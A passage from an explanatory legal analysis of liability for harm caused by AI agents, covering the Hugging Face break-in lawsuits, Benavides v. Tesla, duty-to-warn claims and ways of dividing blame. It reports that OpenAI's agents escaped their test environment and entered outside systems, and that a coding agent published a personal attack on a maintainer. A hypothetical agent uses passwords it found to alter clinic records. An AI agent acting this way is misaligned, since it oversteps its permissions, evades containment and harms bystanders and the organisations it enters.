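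These decisions apply imperfectly to a chatbot company. OpenAI did not treat Van Rootselaar, and it lacks a psychologist's professional training in predicting violence. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), California's Supreme Court confirmed that defendants who did not create a danger generally have a duty to protect people from it only if they have a special relationship with the victim or the attacker. Selling somebody a subscription does not usually create such a relationship. *Thompson* would also be a serious obstacle if the chats threatened no particular person or school.

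The claimants can reply that OpenAI knew more than a typical seller. Its systems had flagged the account for gun violence, and the company could read the conversations and ban the user. People also tell chatbots things they might otherwise tell a therapist. If the allegation about the investigators is true, trained staff had already decided she was dangerous, and a telephone call would have taken almost no effort.

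A wider duty to report every suspicious chat would be much harder to justify. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 million people use a chatbot and 500 of them are planning an attack. A filter that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users would produce 450 correct alerts and about 50,000 false ones. If the company reported them all, the police would have to visit more than a hundred innocent people for each planner. If human reviewers dismissed 99% of the false alerts and kept 90% of the correct ones, the police would receive about 500 false reports and 405 correct ones.

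A sensible duty would therefore begin only after a person at the company had reviewed the chats and found a credible threat. Because this rule could tempt companies to employ fewer reviewers, a court or legislature would also have to require a reasonable amount of review. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, objects to letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. A statute could set one standard for all AI companies, while lawsuits would take years to do so.

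Even if a court recognized a duty, the Tumbler Ridge claimants would have to prove that a call to police in June 2025 would probably have prevented a shooting eight months later, a longer gap than in *Tarasoff*.

OpenAI faces a similar dispute over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A widow who alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

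### An insurer and a flood of court filings

A user can also harm a non-user through the courts. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in March 2026 over legal work ChatGPT did for a woman who had once claimed disability benefits.

She had settled with Nippon and given up her claim. According to Nippon, she later asked ChatGPT about her lawyer's advice, and its answer encouraged her to fire him. She used ChatGPT to write papers asking a judge to reopen the case. After the judge refused, she filed dozens more, some of them in a new lawsuit. Nippon wants $300,000 for its costs and $10 million in punitive damages. OpenAI says the complaint has no merit.

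Nippon lost only money, so a negligence claim would probably fail. It instead accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract, abusing the legal process and practising law without a licence. The interference claim requires that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intended to disrupt it. ChatGPT may have processed the settlement papers without any OpenAI employee seeing them, and courts have little experience of treating a developer as knowing what its model processes.

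Judges can already deal with such filings more simply, by fining people who make baseless claims or restricting what they file. That would stop some of the waste without making OpenAI liable for everything its users file in court, but it would not reimburse Nippon if the woman could not pay.

### Benavides v. Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) involved Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that can steer, brake and accelerate a car while a person supervises it. Autopilot is not a frontier model, but the case is useful because a jury heard all the evidence about an injured bystander, a careless user and the company that made the system.

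In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it with his foot on the accelerator. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. Benavides died, and Angulo was badly injured.

Her family and Angulo argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had done too little to keep them attentive and had exaggerated what the system could do. Tesla blamed McGee alone. It pointed out that pressing the accelerator overrode the car's speed control, and said no car at the time would have prevented the crash. McGee accepted blame but testified that he had trusted the system too much. He had already settled with the claimants.

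The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. In Florida, each party generally pays only its own share of compensatory damages, which cover the victims' losses. The jury also awarded punitive damages against Tesla alone.

| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Losses of Benavides's parents | $59 million |
| Losses of Angulo | $70 million |
| Total compensatory damages | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% share | $42.6 million |
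| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total for Tesla to pay | $242.6 million |

Tesla said it would appeal, which would take the case to the Eleventh Circuit in Atlanta. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. One point in dispute is the size of the punitive award, because Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would be about $128 million if based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages and $387 million if based on the full amount, so the $200 million award is within it only if the full amount is used.

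The verdict shows that a maker can be liable even when the user was obviously careless. A lawyer for Ruth Keller could likewise argue that the travel-software company's poor settings did not excuse the model's developer. But splitting the damages can leave a bystander with less than the full award. McGee's share of the compensatory damages was about $86 million, far more than most drivers could pay. If a jury in a state with Florida's rule put most of the blame for Keller's injury on a small software company, she might never collect that company's share.

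Trials like this are rare because companies often settle. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona, and Uber settled with her relatives within two weeks. Cruise, a robotaxi company, reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to a woman whom one of its cars dragged along a San Francisco street in 2023. The settlements paid Herzberg's relatives and the injured woman sooner than a trial could have, but gave other courts no ruling to follow.

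### Lawsuits over the break-ins of 2026

At least three lawsuits cite the 2026 break-ins by AI agents. Advocacy groups brought two and California brought one. None of the companies that the agents broke into appears to have sued.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September over the Hugging Face break-in. Lotz (2026) called the case a landmark in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. LASST wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

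LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission. It also cites AB 316, a state law that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. AB 316 removes that defence, but it does not establish that OpenAI knew what its agents were doing. Proving knowledge could be LASST's biggest problem, because OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it ended.

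Another difficulty is that the computers belonged to Hugging Face. The computer crime law lets the owner or lessee of a computer or data sue for its losses, so an outside group has to sue under a different law. On 12 November four non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in, the false murder tip and other incidents. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They say they had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the dangers (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026).

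That kind of loss can be enough to sue. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court let an organisation sue under the same law because it had spent staff time responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission. But private claimants can win only court orders and the return of their own money under this law, not damages, so a victory for the non-profits would pay Hugging Face nothing. A judge may also hesitate to halt a whole industry's work when a narrower order, such as keeping test agents off the internet, would address the incidents in the complaint.

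A few days later, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 16 November 2026). OpenAI complained that the lawsuit "appears to single out" the company. A state can usually enforce its laws without proving that it lost money, so it avoids the main obstacle facing the advocacy groups. More than a dozen state attorneys general had already asked OpenAI to keep its records of the incident.

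Federal hacking law has been less promising for companies that want to keep agents out. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that on 5 August an appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that the AI company Perplexity broke that law when its agents secretly entered private Amazon customer accounts. But Perplexity's agents were working for human users, whereas nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to enter Hugging Face.

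### Why victims may not sue

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said in August that he had no plans to sue OpenAI, though he was worried about attacks by agents whose makers nobody holds accountable. He does not appear to have explained why in detail, but a company in his position has several reasons not to sue.

OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, and the two companies work in the same small industry. A lawsuit could cost Hugging Face more than it recovered, since ordinary negligence law may not cover staff time spent investigating. OpenAI's lawyers could demand Hugging Face's security records and use them to argue that it was partly to blame. Those records might then help Hugging Face's customers sue it for failing to protect their data. A smaller victim might prefer to accept the developer's help with repairs, and some organisations may not know that an agent was ever in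 their systems.

California's computer crime law would remove part of the financial problem, because a system's owner who wins can recover the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered or damaged the system, and a court can also award legal fees. Hugging Face would still have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Hugging Face has three years from discovering the damage to sue under this law, so Delangue can wait to see how the courts treat LASST's case.

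## Why is it hard to say who caused harm done by an autonomous AI?

The harmful act may not have been anyone's choice, and the companies a victim might sue hold most of the evidence. Ruth Keller, whose allergy note the AI travel agent deleted, would first have to learn that an AI had changed her record, and whose AI it was. She would then have to trace the change to somebody's carelessness and, for some claims, prove what that person knew or intended. Even if she won, one of the parties at fault might have no money to pay her.

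### Which system did it, and whose was it?

The clinic's computers would show that someone had used a clerk's password to merge two files, along with the time and internet address. At first this would point to the clerk. But the address would probably belong to a cloud company that rents machines to thousands of businesses, so Keller's lawyer would have to trace the connection through several organisations' records.

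| Record | Who holds it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Login history | The clinic | The account, the time and the internet address |
| Rental records | The cloud company | Which business was using that address |
| Task log | The travel-software company | Which customer's task it was, and each step the agent took |
| Model records | The developer | Which version of the model ran, what it read and what it produced |
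| Instructions | The engineering firm | What the office manager asked for |

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) calls this the "agent attribution gap". Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack on its computers, but could not tell from the traffic that it should contact OpenAI. The paper proposes that victims send an AI company the details of a suspicious contact, which the company would match to a particular run of an agent. Agents would not have to reveal their operators to every website they visit. The paper accepts that human attackers are just as hard to trace. The procedure would help Keller if some company had records to search, but there might be no such records if the agent used a downloaded model on somebody's own machine.

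Identifiers help only if they are specific enough. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes that two agents built from the same release share a version tag and a model hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights. A hash could therefore lead Keller to the developer but not to the customer. The paper favours a unique cryptographic identifier for each agent. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to know whether such schemes would work on a large scale.

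Agents may also not identify themselves. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), the AI company Perplexity got round Amazon's attempts to block its shopping agent by not sending the line of text that normally identifies a browser. Ordinary browsers and privacy tools also leave this line out every day, so its absence is poor evidence of bad intentions.

Even when an AI agent has a unique identifier, it may not be traceable to a person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes organisations whose agents work through a shared account, or serve several people without recording who asked for what. It says mature technology already exists to prevent this, so a company that never linked its agents to anyone would find it hard to argue that doing so was too much trouble. The person named on the register could also be a front for someone else. *Accountable yet Anonymous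 AI Agents* (2026) warns that a "definite" legal person is not always the responsible one.

Sometimes the evidence may point to two parties without showing which one caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not prove whose shot had hit his eye. California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he was not responsible. If agents run by two careless companies had entered the clinic's records on the same night, Keller could ask a court to apply the same rule. She could not use it against every business that ran the same model, because most of them would have done nothing careless.

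### What a log can prove

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build logs of what an agent read, which tools it used, what happened and how it reasoned, including the plans it rejected. Businesses that deploy agents should protect these logs from tampering. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep the records consistent.

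*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) argues that the harm lies in a sequence of actions, so the order of events matters. The travel agent opened an email, signed in to a website and combined two incomplete files. An office worker might do any of these things on a normal day. Only the sequence shows that the agent took a password from one organisation's mailbox and used it to alter another organisation's records.

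A log can also help show whether an outsider tampered with the system. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), a paper about a personal AI agent, notes that without a record of the agent's decisions, it is hard to tell whether the agent followed hidden instructions or made its own mistake. If the log shows that the agent read a malicious hotel page just before it entered the clinic's records, the developer can blame an outsider, but that excuse is much weaker if no such page appears.

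Likely defendants keep the logs that could help show who caused the harm, which gives them a conflict of interest. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, acknowledges this conflict but proposes a method of dividing blame that depends heavily on the logs. Courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence, let a jury infer that missing records were unfavourable to the company, or make the company disprove the victim's account. Yao would also treat poor logging as evidence that the product's design was defective.

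That would give companies a good reason to keep records, but American companies generally have to preserve evidence only once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. The travel-software company might innocently delete its logs after 30 days, before Keller's doctor had prescribed the penicillin. Keeping everything for years would put customers at risk, because the logs would contain their private messages and passwords.

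Victims may not know that there are logs they could request. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says OpenAI did not disclose its agents' takeovers of the German wiki and RubyGems, a code-sharing site, until outside researchers had uncovered them.

### Which human choice led to the act?

Suppose that Keller's lawyer obtains all the records. They contain no instruction to enter the clinic's system, but they reveal four earlier choices.

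- **Training.** The developer rewarded the model for finishing tasks and did little to discourage it from using other people's passwords.
- **Release.** In the developer's tests, the model used passwords it came across in 40 of 2,000 runs. The developer released it anyway and mentioned the result in a technical document.
- **Configuration.** The travel-software company gave the agent the firm's whole mailbox, although it needed only the travel messages. The agent normally asked before signing in to a new website, but users could switch this off with one click.
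- **The task.** The office manager asked for a trip to Ghana. Tired of approving every step, she had switched off the questions after reading a one-line warning that the agent might sign in to other services.

All of them could truthfully say that they never chose to merge two patients' files. For a negligence claim, Keller needs to show that one of these choices was careless and that a careful choice would probably have prevented her injury. She does not need to prove that anyone chose to merge the files.

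That can be hard to prove for training, because even a developer may not be able to explain why its model took a particular step. One way to test for a cause is to replay the task with a single change, as Anthropic did to see whether clearer instructions would have stopped one of its models' break-ins. Suppose the agent enters the clinic's records in 70 of 100 replays, but in only 10 of 100 when it has to ask first. If the questions never make things worse, they would have prevented 60 of the 70 bad outcomes, or about 86%. A civil claimant normally has to show that a claim is more likely than not to be true, so this would be good evidence that the missing questions caused the merger.

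Now suppose that better training would have cut the number of bad outcomes from 70 to 50. It would have prevented only 20 of the 70, or about 29%. Even if the developer was careless to skip the training, Keller could still fail to prove that skipping it caused the harm. Replays also require the same model and a faithful copy of what the agent saw, and Keller would probably need the developer's help or a court order to get both.

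When the evidence is unclear, blame can fall on the nearest human. After an Uber test car killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and instead charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment (Mukherjee and Chang, *Operational Agency*, 2026). The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The office manager and the clinic's clerk could easily be blamed in the same way.

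The Cruise robotaxi had no driver to blame for the accident, so investigators examined its design. The car's software mistook the collision for a side impact and began to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet. Engineers had decided in advance what the car would do after a side impact, though nobody chose to drag her. A frontier model is harder to examine in this way because its developer usually has not written a rule for each situation.

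### Foreseeable in kind, if not in detail

The test of proximate cause is hard to apply to AI agents, because neither the developer nor a user who types one sentence and leaves the agent to work alone can predict each step the model will take. Yao worries that if nobody could foresee how the harm would happen, proximate cause becomes a fiction that courts apply afterwards.

But a defendant can be liable without having foreseen exactly how the harm would happen, as Cardozo accepted in *Palsgraf*. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a careless person is generally liable for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct careless. A later event does not break the chain of causation if it was a foreseeable result of those risks. Applying this to AI agents, Mukherjee and Chang argue that when a developer builds a system with a known tendency to do harm, the system's harmful act is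 that risk coming true, so it does not excuse the developer. The law professor Anat Lior similarly argues that failures of AI systems to behave as intended are foreseeable as a class, even if particular failures are not.

The result depends on how generally a court describes the harm. It is always foreseeable that an agent might "cause some harm", so foreseeability would limit nothing if the court used that description. Hardly anyone would ever be liable if the court instead required the developer to foresee that an agent booking a flight to Ghana might merge the files of two people called R. Keller. A sensible description between these extremes is the risk of a misused password and damaged records, and the developer had already seen passwords misused 40 times. Some harms would be unforeseeable even under this broader description, such as the fire in the earlier example of the repeated fax.

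Mukherjee and Chang would also use the system's own records as evidence of what its developer could foresee. If an agent's log contains a warning that its next step is probably illegal, they argue, the developer cannot call the result unforeseeable, just as a drug company cannot ignore side effects predicted by its own trials. This is persuasive when the developer had a practical way to act on the warnings. They also suggest that developers may be responsible for known risks described in a model's training data, though they leave the limits to the courts. Those limits would have to be strict, because a model trained on much of the internet has processed descriptions of almost every kind of accident, and its developer could otherwise be held to have foreseen them all.

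Scholars disagree about how much the law needs to change. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that today's agents are more like traditional products than people commonly assume. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still sees essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers. Herbosch's view fits Keller's case fairly well, since a court can already describe the risk in general terms. But Yao points out that general foreseeability can establish a duty of care without showing how to divide blame among a developer, a deployer and a user.

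### Whose state of mind counts?

Negligence does not require a guilty mind, so Keller could sue for carelessness even if nobody meant to enter the clinic's system. By contrast, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, generally punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. A victim can sue under the Act only if someone violated it, so a civil claim raises the same question of intent.

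In *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026), a federal appeals court called Perplexity's shopping agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the court found that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, but the users who sent the agent there had. As the law firm ZwillGen explains, Amazon had argued that the agent's actions were Perplexity's because the agent navigated the site on instructions from Perplexity's servers. The judges decided only the access question and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort.

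The ruling leaves open what happens when a developer is the only user, as OpenAI was in the Hugging Face break-in. By the court's reasoning, OpenAI itself may have accessed the computers, but prosecutors would still have to prove intent. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes Justice Department guidance that prosecutors must show the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised, but OpenAI found out only afterwards.

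The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the published accounts would read like an indictment with a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". A company can be guilty of a crime that its employee commits at work for its benefit, because the law attributes the employee's intent to the company. But the law does not recognise intent in an AI agent, so there is none to attribute to the company.

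*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), by three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, suggests another route. Part of the Act covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without permission and "recklessly causes damage". The paper argues that it could be reckless to switch off a powerful model's safeguards while leaving it a path to the internet. However, the access must still be intentional, because recklessness applies only to the damage.

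Both precedents are weak comparisons to the OpenAI case because the defendants meant their software to reach other people's systems. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a student released a self-copying program that spread across the early internet and did more damage than he intended. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a judge let a claim proceed over a Porsche software update that allegedly damaged a car's system. OpenAI, by contrast, had built a closed environment to keep its agents away from outsiders, although the containment failed.

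Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks only the first company to suffer such an escape could say it did not know its system might behave this way. This argument is strong in a negligence case but less convincing in a criminal trial, because knowing that agents sometimes escape is different from knowing that one is inside a particular company's computers. Evidence that managers saw an attack in progress and let it continue would help a prosecutor more.

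Federal officials have shown little interest in bringing such cases. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (ABC News, 2026) reports that FBI director Kash Patel suggested in September that the bureau would focus on people who create models to commit crimes. Prosecutors had filed no charges over OpenAI's break-ins by mid-October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). A June executive order directs the attorney general to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI, but it does not change what prosecutors must prove. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) suggests that Congress may need to act.

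California's computer crime law may be more useful, since it also covers a person who causes access to a computer. The court in *Amazon v. Perplexity* thought Amazon was unlikely to win under that law either, because Perplexity's users had chosen to visit Amazon. A developer that runs its own agents can't attribute the choice to users, though a claimant must still prove that the developer acted knowingly.

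Making an AI system a legal person would let victims sue it, but a court cannot jail a program, and the program would own only what its makers gave it. Keller could win against the travel agent itself and collect nothing, while the companies behind it avoided paying. The European Parliament once recommended studying legal personhood for advanced robots, but the European Union's advisory bodies rejected the idea, Mukherjee and Chang write.

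### What California's AB 316 changes

California's AB 316 stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from blaming harm on the system's autonomy. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and is now Civil Code section 1714.46.

The law leaves most other arguments standing. It expressly allows evidence about causation and foreseeability, and the text that California (2025) enacted also allows evidence of comparative fault, meaning how much other people were to blame. If Keller sued in California, the developer could therefore still argue any of the following:

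- A different company's model changed the record.
- It tested the model with reasonable care.
- No reasonable developer could have foreseen this kind of harm.
- The software company and the office manager were more at fault.

The third argument will be the hardest to deal with. A developer might say that it could not have foreseen the merger because the agent chose its own steps. A judge would have to decide whether that is legitimate evidence about foreseeability or the forbidden defence in different words. The judge could reasonably let the developer show what it knew and tested, but not let it treat autonomy itself as proof that it could not have foreseen the merger.

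AB 316 also creates no new duty of care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of the bill that state law already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The law firm Baker Botts calls the final ban "narrow but targeted", which seems right. It prevents a bad argument from ending a case early, but Keller still has to prove everything she would have had to prove without it.

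Srinivasan (2026) criticises the law's assumption that one company builds a system, another deploys it and a user directs it. Agents can now call on other agents, whose owners may never have heard of the original user. Srinivasan wants legislators to require technology for tracing agents before harm occurs. That would help Keller more than AB 316 does, because AB 316 only bans one defence, which doesn't help her until she has found a defendant.

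### Yao's method: what were the user and the agent doing?

Yao proposes dividing responsibility by examining how the user and the agent worked together. The method draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people who act together fit their plans to one another. Users often rely on an agent as if it shared plans in this sense, though Yao does not claim that AI systems do. Yao looks for the point where the agent's actions departed from what the user had authorised.

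Yao distinguishes three types of interaction:

- In **pure tool use**, a person controls each step, as with a calculator. Ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply.
- In **collaborative planning**, the person may set the goal while the agent chooses the means. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, whose careless methods are generally not the customer's responsibility. The agent may also give advice that a person carries out, which Yao compares to professional advice.
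- In **autonomous drift**, the agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it. Yao compares this to a delivery driver who abandons his route to visit a friend. Lawyers call this a "frolic", and the employer is usually not liable for it.

A court would classify the harmful step rather than the whole incident. It would ask four questions of the log:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
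3. Was the step within the agent's stated abilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent do something high-risk, such as an irreversible act or one that affected outsiders, without asking first?

One of Yao's examples is a real complaint from a bystander, a software maintainer who reported in February 2026 that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes and write a blog, and did not review the post. Yao treats the original assignment as collaborative planning and the attack as a shift towards drift. Because the agent published the post without approval, the case raises a separate question about the design.

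In Keller's case, the office manager set a goal, and the log connects the trip to the missing certificate, the password and the clinic's records. The agent had no permission to enter those records, and it made a dangerous change without asking. Yao's method would therefore treat the merger as collaborative planning with an unauthorised means. The main candidate for liability would be the developer or the software company, because they built an agent that could make such a change unchecked. The office manager could be partly responsible because she switched off the agent's questions, but a one-line warning would hardly excuse the companies for an agent that used other people's passwords.

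The contractor comparison explains why the firm might not have to pay, but it explains less well why the developer should. Ordinary law makes the careless contractor pay, and here the contractor is software. Yao therefore compares the developer to someone who gives a contractor dangerous tools without limiting their use. A court could accept that comparison, but it would still have to find separately that there was negligence or a defective product.

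### The Operational Agency method: how much did each choice matter?

Mukherjee and Chang use the system's design to trace its actions back to people, an approach they call "Operational Agency." They treat the goals the developer trained or programmed the system to achieve as evidence of purpose. They treat what the system could predict as evidence of what people should have foreseen, and its safeguards, or lack of them, as evidence of how careful those people were.

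The next step is to draw a diagram with a point for each person, company and AI system, and arrows showing how one influenced another. The court labels each arrow with what happened and gives it a heavy, moderate or light weight, using the three kinds of evidence. An AI system cannot be liable, so the court follows the arrows back to the people and companies behind it.

One example is an imaginary research bot that creates other bots to copy protected material. A user who innocently asks for a market report gets a light weight, while one who tells the bot to get past a competitor's access restrictions gets a heavy weight. The developer gets a heavy weight in both cases because its tests and logs had shown a risk of illegal copying and its safeguards were weak.

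The diagram for Keller's case might look like this:

| Arrow | What happened | Plausible weight |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to agent | Released the model after it used found passwords in 40 tests | Heavy |
| Software company to agent | Gave it the whole mailbox and made the safety questions easy to switch off | Moderate |
| Office manager to agent | Gave it an innocent task but switched off the questions | Light to moderate |
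| Agent to clinic's records | Used the password and merged the files | None of its own, since the agent cannot be liable |

Under both methods, the developer cannot blame the agent. Yao's method mainly separates the user's responsibility from that of the developer or deployer. The diagram has separate arrows for the developer and the software company, so it is more useful for deciding how much each should pay.

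The two approaches also differ when the facts change slightly. Suppose the agent already had the certificate and merged the two files only to tidy them up. The merger would then have no connection to the trip. Yao would call it drift, free the firm from responsibility for it and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. Mukherjee and Chang would keep the same diagram, perhaps with a lighter arrow from the office manager, and their method would not by itself make the case one of strict liability.

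Yao's method has an odd result for Keller. Her injury is the same whether the agent merged her file to get a certificate or to tidy up, yet what she has to prove could depend on one line in a log she has never seen. The diagram avoids this problem but is much vaguer. Two juries could see the same test results and disagree about whether to give them heavy or moderate weight, and the method has no rule for converting those words into percentages.

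The methods also need different evidence. Yao's method relies on the task log, while Mukherjee and Chang's also uses design documents, test reports and company emails. If the software company had deleted its logs, Keller could still use the developer's test results to draw part of the diagram. She would have to pay experts to read them, which might cost more than a small claim was worth.

### How is the loss divided?

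A jury would probably choose the percentages. Suppose the penicillin leaves Keller with brain damage, and $10 million of her losses remain after she settles with the clinic. The jury puts 50% of the blame on the developer, 30% on the software company and 20% on the engineering firm, which is legally responsible for its office manager's actions. The firm is bankrupt and has no insurance.

Under several liability, which Florida applied in the Tesla Autopilot case, each defendant pays only its own share. Keller gets $5 million from the developer and $3 million from the software company, but does not recover the remaining $2 million.

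Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole $10 million from either solvent company. If the developer pays it all, it can recover $3 million from the software company but nothing from the firm. In some states, a court would instead divide the firm's unpaid $2 million share between the other two in proportion to their blame. The developer would owe five-eighths, or $1.25 million, and the software company would owe $750,000.

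| Who bears the loss in the end | Several liability | Joint and several, developer pays first | Joint and several, missing share divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (50%) | $5 million | $7 million | $6.25 million |
| Software company (30%) | $3 million | $3 million | $3.75 million |
| Engineering firm (20%) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Ruth Keller | $2 million | $0 | $0 |

Many states mix the two rules. In a California negligence case, defendants are generally jointly liable for financial losses but pay only their own shares of damages for pain and suffering. If Keller's loss was $6 million for care and $4 million for pain and suffering, she could collect the full $6 million, plus $2 million from the developer and $1.2 million from the software company, but not the remaining $800,000.

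In Texas, a defendant is generally jointly liable only if its share of the blame is above 50%. If the developer's share were exactly 50%, it would pay $5 million. If the jury shifted one percentage point of blame from the firm to the developer, the developer could have to pay all $10 million. Neither Yao's categories nor a diagram of heavy and light arrows is nearly precise enough to justify that difference.

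Companies object that joint liability can be unfair to a defendant that did little wrong. A developer with 5% of the blame might have to pay all the damages if the others were bankrupt, and lawyers would have a reason to sue the richest company in every case. A threshold like the one in Texas deals with part of this objection but leaves some victims unpaid.

The argument for joint liability is even stronger when the victim is an innocent bystander. If the firm is bankrupt and somebody has to lose $2 million, it is fairer for the loss to fall on a company whose carelessness helped cause the injury than on a patient who did nothing. The developer can also choose which businesses it sells to and require them to carry insurance. Several liability gives it much less reason to do so, since it loses nothing when a small company builds a dangerous agent on its model and then cannot pay.

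## Should developers pay even when they were careful?

Under current American law, a developer that took reasonable care usually owes an injured stranger nothing. If nobody was careless in Ruth Keller's case, a jury would have no blame to divide, and she would bear the whole loss. Weil thinks developers should pay even when they were careful. Ramakrishnan would still require carelessness but make it much easier to prove. They disagree most about harm that careful engineers do not yet know how to prevent. Neither rule works well for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer.

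### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil argues that courts look at negligence too narrowly. If he ran someone over in his SUV, a court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to others. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, looking for a missed precaution and ignoring the decision to build and release a system that its makers poorly understand.

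This leaves a gap when a developer has taken every known precaution, because AI safety is an unsolved technical problem and the best known methods may not be good enough. Weil writes in a July 2026 manuscript, which Ramakrishnan quotes, that "negligence doctrine has no purchase" in such cases. An agent like the phishing agent described earlier can then do something that would be a crime or a tort if a person did it, and nobody is liable.

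If a clerk at the engineering firm had used the clinic's password and carelessly merged the two files while arranging the trip, the firm would probably have had to pay Ruth Keller, however carefully it had chosen and supervised the clerk. If the firm replaces the clerk with an AI agent that does the same thing, she may have no claim against anyone. The firm saves a salary and also avoids liability, although she is in just as much danger. This is a good reason to make somebody pay without proof of carelessness. But it applies most directly to the firm, which is in the employer's position, so Weil needs another reason to make the developer pay.

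Weil's reason is that developers know more than regulators or courts about their systems' capabilities and weaknesses. If they had to pay for all the harm, they would use that knowledge to decide whether to do more research, add a safeguard or delay a release. He does not think this would hold back useful AI. If a system's benefits exceed its risks, he argues, developers and their customers should be willing to cover the cost of the harm through higher prices.

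Weil (2026) still considers the existing rules inadequate. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, published on 30 October 2026, he called for three legal changes to hold AI companies responsible for catastrophic risks and for what their systems do.

### What would a careful developer do?

Suppose a developer has taken all the usual precautions, but its agents are still expected to cause $20 million of harm to strangers next year. Another $8 million of research would halve the expected harm.

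| | Cost of research | Expected harm to strangers | Developer pays under negligence | Developer pays under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further research | $0 | $20 million | $0 | $20 million |
| Further research | $8 million | $10 million | $8 million | $18 million |

The developer does the research under strict liability because doing so saves it $2 million. Under negligence, it saves $8 million by skipping the research, and bystanders suffer twice as much harm.

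The negligence figures assume that courts would accept the usual precautions as reasonable care. A court that applied the Hand formula to the research itself would find a company negligent for not doing it, since the research costs $8 million and would prevent $10 million of harm. But a judge may hesitate to call a company careless for not doing research whose results were uncertain beforehand.

Even if a victim could show that the developer was careless not to do safety research, she would have trouble proving that this caused her injury. If the research would have prevented half the accidents, there is only a 50% chance that it would have prevented hers, and courts usually require more than 50%. The developer could therefore avoid liability to every victim despite having been careless.

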